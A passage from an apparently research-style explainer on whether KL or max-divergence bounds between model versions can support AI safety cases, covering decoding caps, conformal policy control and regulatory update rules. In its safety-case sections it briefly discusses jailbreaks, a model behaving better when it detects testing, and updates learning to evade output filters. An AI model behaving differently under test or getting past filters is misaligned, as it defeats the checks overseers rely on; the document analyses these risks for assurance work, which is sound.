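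Cohen also reviews experimental evidence from an attack called VA3, in which a user with only ordinary access to a protected image generator could reliably get it to produce infringing images. The tested protection differed from the original algorithm, so the result leaves some doubt about whether the original is also vulnerable. Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may still be useful in many ordinary settings.

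Cohen's alternative, clean-room protection, covers everything a user does with the model. It compares what the user produces with what the same user would produce if the work and everything derived from it had been removed from the model's training data. If copying is unlikely enough in that case, it must also be unlikely with the real model. Training with differential privacy, which limits how much any single item in the training data can affect the result, provides this protection if no copyrighted work contributes to more than one item. Removing duplicates that thoroughly is hard for web-scale data.

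### A KL budget for each token

He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, use near access-freeness with KL divergence and enforce the limit while the model writes. They combine a small safe model, trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text, with a larger "risky" model that may have memorised copyrighted books. The safe model is the reference. At each token, the program does the following:

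1. It computes both models' next-token distributions.
2. It adds k nats to an allowance and subtracts the divergence used so far.
3. If the risky model's KL divergence from the safe one is within the allowance, it samples from the risky model. If the allowance is zero, it samples from the safe model.
4. Otherwise it samples from a weighted geometric mean of the two, with the weight chosen so that the divergence from the safe model exactly equals the allowance.

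Unused allowance carries over to later tokens. The program also starts with a debt, which is larger when the risky model assigns much higher probability to some of the prompt's tokens than the safe model does, a sign that it has memorised the source. With k = 1.5 and a debt of 6 nats, the first four tokens come from the safe model alone. If the two models' predictions then match, the allowance reaches 15 nats by the fourteenth token.

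By the chain rule, the divergence of the whole output is at most k times the maximum number of tokens. He and colleagues generated up to 200 tokens and tested values of k from 0.1 to 20, so the limits on the whole output ranged from 20 to 4,000 nats.

They tested the method on passages from 16 copyrighted novels, using six measures of overlap with the original text. They call protection high if it removes at least 75 per cent of the difference in copying between the risky and safe models. With Llama 3.1 70B as the risky model and a safe model of 1.8 billion parameters, the best setting with high protection scored 4.02 out of 5 for fluency, and 53 per cent of the factual claims in the biographies it generated were correct. The safe model alone scored 3.0 and 9 per cent, and the strongest competing method with high protection scored 3.77 and 44 per cent.

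### What 300 nats prove

A typical high-protection setting is k = 1.5, for a total of 300 nats. The next table shows what can be proved from the KL limit alone at four of the tested settings. The last column is for a particular 200-token passage, assuming the safe model gives each token a probability of 5 per cent.

| k per token | Total limit | Ceiling for a one-in-a-million event | Ceiling for the 200-token passage |
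|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 nats | 100% | 3.4% |
| 1.5 | 300 nats | 100% | 50% |
| 3 | 600 nats | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 4,000 nats | 100% | 100% |

At k = 1.5, the theorem would allow the model to recite the whole passage half the time, so it doesn't explain the measured protection.

The program's rules are stricter than the theorem because the allowance applies along every text, not only on average. A policy that recites the passage half the time and otherwise follows the safe model would satisfy the theorem but break the program's rules. With 1.5 nats available at each token, the passage's next token can have a probability of at most 70 per cent. The chance of reciting all 200 tokens is then about 10⁻³¹, and dividing the allowance unevenly among them would lower it further.

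This extra protection depends on copying being a long series of unlikely choices. He and colleagues found that the two models' next-token distributions differ most when the risky model continues a copyrighted book, with large differences at many tokens, so the program intervenes repeatedly. But suppose a harm depends only on the tenth token. If the models agree on the first nine and there is no debt, the allowance at the tenth is 15 nats. That is enough to raise a token's probability from one in a million under the safe model to certainty, if the risky model strongly favours it.

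He and colleagues also tested a version that limits max divergence. It multiplies the risky model's probabilities by a constant and caps each result at e^a times the safe model's probability, where a is the current allowance. The constant is chosen so that the capped probabilities add up to 1. This version balanced copying against fluency better than the KL version did, but it balanced copying against factual accuracy worse. It gives the right kind of guarantee for rare events, but the tested budgets are much too large, since even 20 nats would allow an output to be 485 million times as likely as under the safe model.

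### Choosing the cap from labelled outputs

*Conformal Policy Control* describes a method in which an operator sets the highest acceptable average rate of harm, then calculates how much of a new policy's behaviour is compatible with that limit. Prinster and colleagues assume that the operator already has a safe policy that meets the limit, has labelled outputs from that policy, and can compute both policies' probabilities for any output.

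They combine the two policies by capping the new policy's probability for each output at β times the safe policy's, then rescaling. The result is the safe policy when β is low and the new policy when β is high. The next table shows an invented example with β = 2. For comparison, its last column uses the rule from He and colleagues' max-divergence version.

| Output | Safe policy | New policy | Capped, then rescaled | Scaled, then capped |
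|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 70% | 20% | 38% | 40% |
| Harmless answer | 29% | 30% | 58% | 58% |
| Harmful answer | 1% | 50% | 3.8% | 2% |

Before rescaling, the capped probabilities add up to only 0.52, so rescaling raises the harmful answer from 2 to 3.8 per cent. The limit on the likelihood ratio is therefore β divided by that total, not β. When the two policies overlap very little, as in the short story example, the total is tiny and the limit is very weak. The rule in the last column keeps the cap exact, but finding its constant requires summing over all possible outputs, which is easy for a list of tokens but impractical for whole texts.

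Prinster and colleagues don't rely on the cap alone for safety. They choose β in these steps:

1. For a low value of β, weight each labelled output by how much more likely it is under the capped policy than under the policy that produced it.
2. Add one imaginary output that is as harmful as possible and has the largest weight any output could have.
3. Calculate the weighted average harm.
4. Raise β and repeat, stopping before the average exceeds the stated risk level.

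Suppose an operator has 1,000 labelled outputs in the table's proportions, ten of them harmful, and accepts a harm rate of 5 per cent. The estimated harm rate is 4.2 per cent with β = 2 and 6.2 per cent with β = 3, and the method gives a β of about 2.4.

### The guarantee and the results

For losses between 0 and 1, Prinster and colleagues prove that the average harm is at most

α + max(α, 1 − α) · s

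Here α is the stated risk level (not the order of a Rényi divergence), and s measures the relative change in the chosen β when one labelled output is replaced by another. For a rare harm, the second term can easily be the larger one. If replacing one output changes β by 1 per cent on average, the guaranteed upper limit on the risk is about 1 per cent, even when the target is one in a million. The proof also uses exact weights, which require too much computation, so the experiments use approximations.

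The guarantee holds on average over prompts and over possible sets of labelled outputs. It doesn't hold for each prompt separately, and it can fail if the mix of prompts changes.

In the experiments, the method kept harm near or below the stated level, but those levels were high. One task was to choose training examples for a prediction model while avoiding those marked as infeasible, with a limit of 20 per cent. In some cases the limit improved the resulting predictions. In another task, a language model with 14 million parameters proposed improvements to artificial sequences resembling problems in protein engineering. Without control, more than 80 per cent of the proposed sequences soon became infeasible. With a limit somewhat above 60 per cent, the method found slightly better sequences than without one, probably because it wasted fewer attempts.

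### The smallest risk level

The imaginary worst-case output limits how low a risk level this method can support. If none of n labelled outputs is harmful and all weights are equal, the weighted average is still 1/(n + 1). An operator therefore needs at least 999,999 labelled outputs, all harmless, to support a level of one in a million. If the imaginary output has ten times the weight of a typical one, the operator needs about 10 million.

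With fewer labels, the method returns the safe policy, and the operator can rely only on the original assumption that this policy is safe enough.

Prinster and colleagues also tested a related method on medical questions. It filters claims out of answers, without changing the policy, to limit the average share of false claims in each answer. They calibrated it on 70 per cent of a dataset of about 4,850 questions. By the same arithmetic, the lowest limit this could support is about 0.03 per cent, or 300 in a million. The lowest they tested was 0.5 per cent.

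Testing the new policy directly takes a similar number of labels, about three million for a rate of one in a million. But conformal policy control can use labels from the safe policy, so nobody has to deploy the new one to collect them.

### What a cap costs

Caps on individual tokens multiply over an output. If every token has the same cap, keeping the likelihood ratio of a 1,000-token output below 10 means that no token's probability can rise by more than 0.23 per cent of its value under the reference model. The method of He and colleagues carries unused allowance over to later tokens, which lets the model make larger changes where they matter most, but the total allowance is the same. Capping whole outputs avoids the multiplication but makes sampling slower.

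Best-of-16 draws 16 outputs for each one it returns, although the program can draw them in parallel. Prinster and colleagues draw whole outputs from one of the two policies and reject some of them, so that the rest follow the capped distribution. In the example with β = 2, this takes about two draws from the new policy per accepted output, or about four from the safe one. Long texts can take far more draws. If the new policy's outputs typically have a log-ratio of 10 nats and β is 10, the program accepts only about one draw in 2,200.

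Adjusting the probabilities at each token takes much less computation. For the pair of models described above, He and colleagues found that generation was 1.1 times slower than with the risky model alone. If the two models divide text into tokens differently, the program has to work byte by byte. Generation was then 1.5 times slower, and the first byte took 3.6 seconds instead of 0.14, mostly because the program had to calculate the debt.

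The cap also applies to behaviour developers want. If the reference solves a type of problem once in 1,000 attempts, a policy with a factor of 16 can solve it at most 1.6 per cent of the time. Solving it reliably requires a factor of about 1,000, which would also let a one-in-a-million harm rise to one in 1,000. He and colleagues saw a similar effect with facts. As they raised k, accuracy in biographies recovered quickly for well-known people but slowly for obscure ones. The small safe model had never learned the facts about obscure people, so the limit restricted them as it would memorised passages from a novel.

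## Can a divergence bound be a premise in a safety case?

A divergence bound can be a premise in a safety case, but KL limits of the size developers use can't support a claim about a rare harm. Suppose the old version of a model causes some harm once in 10 million outputs, and the developer wants to claim that the new version causes it less than once in a million. A KL limit guarantees this only if it keeps the new version within 1.4 millionths of a nat of the old one, whereas a max divergence limit of 2.3 nats is enough.

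### Claims, arguments and evidence

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as a report that uses evidence to argue, step by step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. The aviation and nuclear power industries already use safety cases.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a common three-part scheme. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false, such as "this assistant gives out nerve-agent recipes in fewer than one in a million outputs". Evidence is what establishes a fact, such as a test of three million outputs that contained no recipes. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. In this example, it would be a statistical rule plus a reason to think that the test prompts resemble real ones.

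AI systems keep changing through retraining, fine-tuning and access to new tools, and Lee and colleagues point out that these changes invalidate static evidence. Aircraft software, by contrast, stays frozen after certification, so evidence about it stays relevant. A company that builds on another firm's AI model may not know when the model has changed.

According to *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026), UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, considers an argument valid if evidence supports every claim and that evidence rests on factual, objective data. After an update, the three million outputs are still good data about the old version, but the claim is now about the new one. The developer can repeat the test or add an argument that connects the two versions.

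Lee and colleagues list the informal argument that system X is safe because it is similar to system Y, which is safe. They warn that such analogies get weaker as the systems diverge. A divergence bound makes the claim of similarity quantitative by setting a numerical limit on how far X diverges from Y.

### Safety cases that change with the system

A dynamic safety case is one that the developer keeps revising as the system changes. Lee and colleagues summarise a version by Cârlan and colleagues that links claims to live measurements, called safety performance indicators, and uses software to help with the revisions. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) notes that engineers also use such indicators for automated vehicles, to monitor whether the claims in a safety argument still hold. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) proposes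 combining design-time proofs, monitoring during operation and structured updates in a single process. However, at most a tenth of the 112 studies that Lee and colleagues reviewed connected claims to operational monitoring and to decisions based on it.

Live indicators can detect some rare harms on a large service. If the rate of harmful outputs rises from one in 10 million to one in a million, a service with 10 million outputs a day produces ten harmful outputs a day instead of one. But a detector that wrongly flags one harmless output in 10,000 would raise 1,000 false alarms a day. Harmful outputs are also counted only after they have reached users, which is too late if they are nerve-agent recipes.

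Some claims in a safety case have to cover versions of a model that don't exist yet. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical assistant that its developer retrains every 24 hours on newly found jailbreaks (prompts that get around its safeguards). Their safety case includes the claim that current tests put a conservative upper bound on the risk one month ahead, and that the developer can fix a growing problem within that month. This claim covers about 30 future versions and is supported by continued attempts to break the safeguards and a model of how much effort attackers will spend. A divergence limit could add support because it restricts versions that nobody has tested.

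*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) distinguishes between claims about one update, claims about later versions, and claims about the process that produces updates. A developer who releases a version every five hours would most like to make a claim about the process. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) formally defines such a claim as a requirement that the model's average score on a fixed distribution of inputs stay within a set limit, whatever new data the model trains on.

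The method computes a region of the model's weights in which every point meets the limit, and moves any update that falls outside back into it. The region is fixed, so the guarantee doesn't weaken with the number of updates. The method worked on tasks such as image classification and hate-speech detection. But the guarantee is about an average estimated from a finite sample, so certifying a harm rate of one in a million would still take millions of test cases.

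Lee and colleagues offer a more conventional template for the claim that a system "remains acceptably safe after update U". The template supports the claim with a formal change procedure, indicators within preset bounds, an audit trail, and a comparison that finds no statistically significant degradation from the earlier version. The comparison is weak evidence about rare harms, because a test of 1,000 outputs would usually miss even a rise from one in 10 million to one in 10,000.

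### The argument in six premises

Written out in full, the argument that the old version was safe and the new one is close looks like this:

1. The reference model produces the harmful event at a rate of at most p.
2. That rate holds for the inputs the new version will receive.
3. The new version's divergence from the reference is at most a stated limit. The premise gives the type of divergence and the order of the two models. It also specifies whether the limit covers tokens, outputs or sessions, and whether it applies to every prompt or only on average.
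4. Any model that satisfies premises 1 to 3 produces the event at a rate of at most q, and q is acceptable.
5. The system that users reach obeys the limit.
6. The reference is still the model that the developer tested, and the tools, users and other systems around the model respond as they did before.

With the KL limits used in practice, premise 4 fails first. If the reference model produces harmful outputs at a rate of one in 10 million, a budget of 0.1 nats allows a harm rate of up to 0.95 per cent, and evidence for the other premises cannot lower that figure. Premise 4 is mathematical, so anyone can check it before running any tests.

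By the 3/n rule, showing that the reference model's rate of harmful outputs is below one in 10 million takes a reliable judge and 30 million outputs, none of them harmful. The same sample can support the premise about inputs if the prompts come from real traffic, but only until that traffic changes. Clymer and colleagues also include in their safety case the condition that the model behaves in tests as it does in use. If the reference model behaves better when it can tell it is being tested, its rate of harmful outputs in use is higher than the measured rate, and keeping another model close to it preserves the higher rate.

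Enforcement is easiest to show when the limit is part of the program that generates text. The evidence is then the code, a check that every request goes through it, and logs of the probabilities it used. A KL penalty during training is much weaker evidence. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues note that regularisation, a soft constraint on how much training can change a model, has no formal guarantees, so the model still needs to be tested again.

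Small doubts about enforcement matter when the target is very low. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the limit isn't working, and that the model would cause the harm once in 1,000 outputs without it. The expected rate is then at least one in 100,000, ten times the target in the example.

A divergence between two models can stand in for a difference in risk if the environment doesn't change. Prinster and colleagues point out that an agent has access to the probabilities each candidate policy gives its actions, but not to how the world will respond to them. If the environment is stationary, only the distribution of actions differs between past data and future use.

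A model's environment can change while the model stays the same. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, imagines a hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery and others use that score to advise on anaesthesia and set alarm thresholds. A routine update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients. The other systems now receive scores outside the range on which they were validated, and they may get worse even though their divergence from their own tested versions is zero.

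Robots have a physical version of this problem. The same command can have a different effect after someone replaces a gripper, and *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) notes that rolling back the software may not restore the old behaviour. To rely on this premise, a developer needs records of the exact reference weights, tools and instructions, and a rule that the safety case must be reviewed again if any of them changes.

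If a max-divergence cap is built into the sampling program, the premises about inputs and environment are probably the weakest, because users and other companies control much of what those premises describe. If a developer is 95 per cent sure of each of the five non-mathematical premises, and the doubts are independent, the developer can be only 77 per cent sure that all five are true.

### One case, two budgets

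The refusal example makes the case at the start concrete. One prompt in 10,000 is a dangerous request, and the reference complies with one such request in 1,000, so its overall harm rate is one in 10 million prompts. The claim is that the next version's overall rate will stay below one in a million.

The KL budget is approximately p · (r ln r − r + 1), where p is the reference model's probability of a harmful output and r is the factor by which that probability may increase. For p = 10⁻⁷ and r = 10, the KL budget is 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ nats and the max-divergence budget is ln 10, or 2.3 nats. The table compares the two budgets for outputs of 1,000 tokens.

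| | KL budget | Max-divergence budget |
|---|---|---|
| Limit that keeps the harm below 10⁻⁶ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ nats | 2.3 nats |
| Average allowance per token | 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ nats | 0.0023 nats |
| Highest success rate on a task the reference solves 1% of the time | 1.017% | 10% |
| Highest success rate on a task it solves 50% of the time | 50.08% | 100% |
| Highest harm rate if the reference's true rate is 10⁻⁶ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |

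The two limits give the same guarantee about this harm, but they allow very different amounts of improvement. Under the KL budget, a success rate of 50 per cent can rise only to 50.08 per cent, so the new version is hardly worth releasing. Under the max-divergence limit, the new version can become reliable at anything the reference already does at least a tenth of the time, but it can't learn a skill that the reference almost never shows.

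The KL budget does better in the last row. If the developer has underestimated the reference rate by a factor of ten, the harm rate can be ten times too high under the max-divergence limit, but about three times too high under the KL budget. The KL budget has this advantage because it is so small.

A developer would also struggle to show that a model meets the KL budget. Certifying this from samples would take about 44 billion outputs, even under the best-case assumptions used earlier. Merely running the same weights on different software might use up the budget. In their worked example for training, Li and colleagues assume a divergence of 0.01 nats between two nearly identical copies of a model, which is 7,000 times the budget.

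Instead of relying on either argument, the developer could test the new version directly. Showing a rate below one in a million takes three million outputs with none harmful, a tenth of the number required for the reference. The argument from closeness therefore requires fewer test outputs overall only if the developer reuses the reference test for more than ten versions. At one release every five hours, the developer would pass ten versions in about two days.

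Both tests need far fewer prompts if the developer samples only prompts that could lead to the harm. If the harm can occur only in answers to dangerous requests, and these make up one in 10,000 prompts, the developer can test the reference on 3,000 of them instead of 30 million ordinary prompts. The safety case then needs the extra premise that no other kind of prompt leads to the harm.

### What a KL limit can still support

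A separate KL budget for a sensitive group of prompts can support a claim about a harm that is rare mainly because few people ask for it. In the example, a budget of 0.014 nats on the dangerous requests keeps compliance below 1 per cent, and keeps the overall rate of dangerous answers below one in a million as long as those requests don't become more common. But a persistent user could get a dangerous answer after about 100 attempts.

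Many safety cases make claims about common failures, and KL limits are suitable for these too. In a case study by Lee and colleagues, an AI reviewer helped a person score bids for government contracts. The AI and the person were inconsistent 2.8 per cent of the time, compared with 3.0 per cent for two human reviewers, and the acceptable limit was 5 per cent. If 2.8 per cent is the true disagreement rate across bids, any update within 0.0072 nats of the tested model would keep that rate below 5 per cent on the same mix of bids.

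A developer could test that update directly with a few hundred bids, so the KL limit saves little work for a failure that is easy to recognise. But the limit also covers every other event at once. The same 0.0072 nats prevents any behaviour that the reference model shows 2.8 per cent of the time from rising above 5 per cent, including behaviours nobody has thought to test. To apply the limit to a particular behaviour, though, someone still has to find out how often the reference model shows it.

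A sudden rise in divergence is also a good reason to run new tests, and developers can detect it during training without labels. But divergence measures every kind of change. If a new version opens every answer with a greeting that the reference used one time in ten, and otherwise matches it, the divergence is 2.3 nats. A tenfold rise in dangerous answers adds only 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ nats over all traffic, so a trigger set at 0.1 nats would respond to the greeting and miss the dangerous answers.

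Measuring the divergence separately on dangerous requests makes the trigger more useful, because the same tenfold rise corresponds to 0.014 nats on those requests. The developer still needs the scheduled tests even if the trigger does not fire, because the model may have changed on prompts outside the measured set.

The remaining argument for a KL limit is that it is one of several safeguards, so it needn't stop every harm alone. Suppose the reference produces harmful outputs at a rate of one in 10 million, and a filter misses one in 1,000 of them. Harmful outputs from the reference then get past the filter at a rate of one in 10 billion. The filter's miss rate may not hold for the new model's harmful outputs, so we can't simply multiply it by the KL ceiling of 0.95 per cent to get a ceiling of about one in 100,000.

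That multiplication is wrong in the worst case, because training can favour exactly the harmful outputs that the filter misses. Those outputs have a rate of one in 10 billion under the reference model, and a KL limit of 0.1 nats allows that rate to rise to 0.59 per cent. The filter therefore lowers the upper bound by less than half. The multiplication is valid under a max-divergence limit of 2.3 nats, because the outputs that get past the filter can become at most ten times as likely, which gives a rate of at most one in a billion.

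Lee and colleagues call an argument from several safeguards a barrier argument and require the safeguards to be independent. A developer who relies on a KL limit and a filter therefore needs evidence that training doesn't reward getting past the filter. The developer could gather some of this evidence by attacking the filter with outputs from the new version of the model. Results from the old version would not show whether the new one had learned to get past the filter.

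### When does an update need new approval?

Regulators of medical devices have had to decide which software changes need a new review. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan with a device. In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the FDA asks for a description of each planned change, a protocol for developing and validating it, and an assessment of its benefits and risks. The protocol must include acceptance criteria fixed in advance. The current version of the guidance, published in August 2025, has the same three parts.

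A change needs no new submission if it is in the authorised plan and the manufacturer follows the protocol. A significant change outside the plan probably needs one. Planned changes must be specific and testable and keep the device within its intended use. They can include retraining on new data. The guidance also allows updates that the software makes automatically, even continuously, but suggests that manufacturers limit the range of these updates.

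The FDA also restricts which version of a device can serve as the reference. Under its 510(k) procedure, a manufacturer shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already authorised, called the predicate. If the predicate has changed under its own plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version before those changes. The changed version can become a predicate once the FDA has cleared it in a later submission. A manufacturer therefore can't make each update the new reference without another review.

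The European Union's AI Act has a similar exception for systems that keep learning. A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which Schnurr explains is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Under the Act's *Recital 128*, changes from continued learning don't count if the provider determined them in advance and assessed them at the start.

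The FDA's and the EU's tests both depend on what the developer planned and assessed, not on how far the new outputs are from the old ones. Cursor's rule for its coding model doesn't use a distance either, since it releases a version if the evaluations show no significant regression. A developer could still include a divergence limit in such a plan, for example as a guardrail on automatic updates, but the regulator would need the other five premises before treating the limit as a bound on risk.

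More precise European criteria may follow. *Article 96*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, which were still in preparation in June 2026. Schnurr suggests that they could include quantitative thresholds, such as limits on changes in performance. He also points to draft guidance for the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, where the test is whether a software update changes the likelihood or impact of known risks. That test is closer to what a safety case needs than a measure of distance is. The high-risk rules will apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg.

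One of Schnurr's examples involves a change that no divergence limit on the model would detect. An employer uses an AI system to rank job applicants and lowers the score needed to reach the shortlist. The model gives every applicant the same score as before, but the lower threshold may change the system's risks enough to raise the question of a new assessment.
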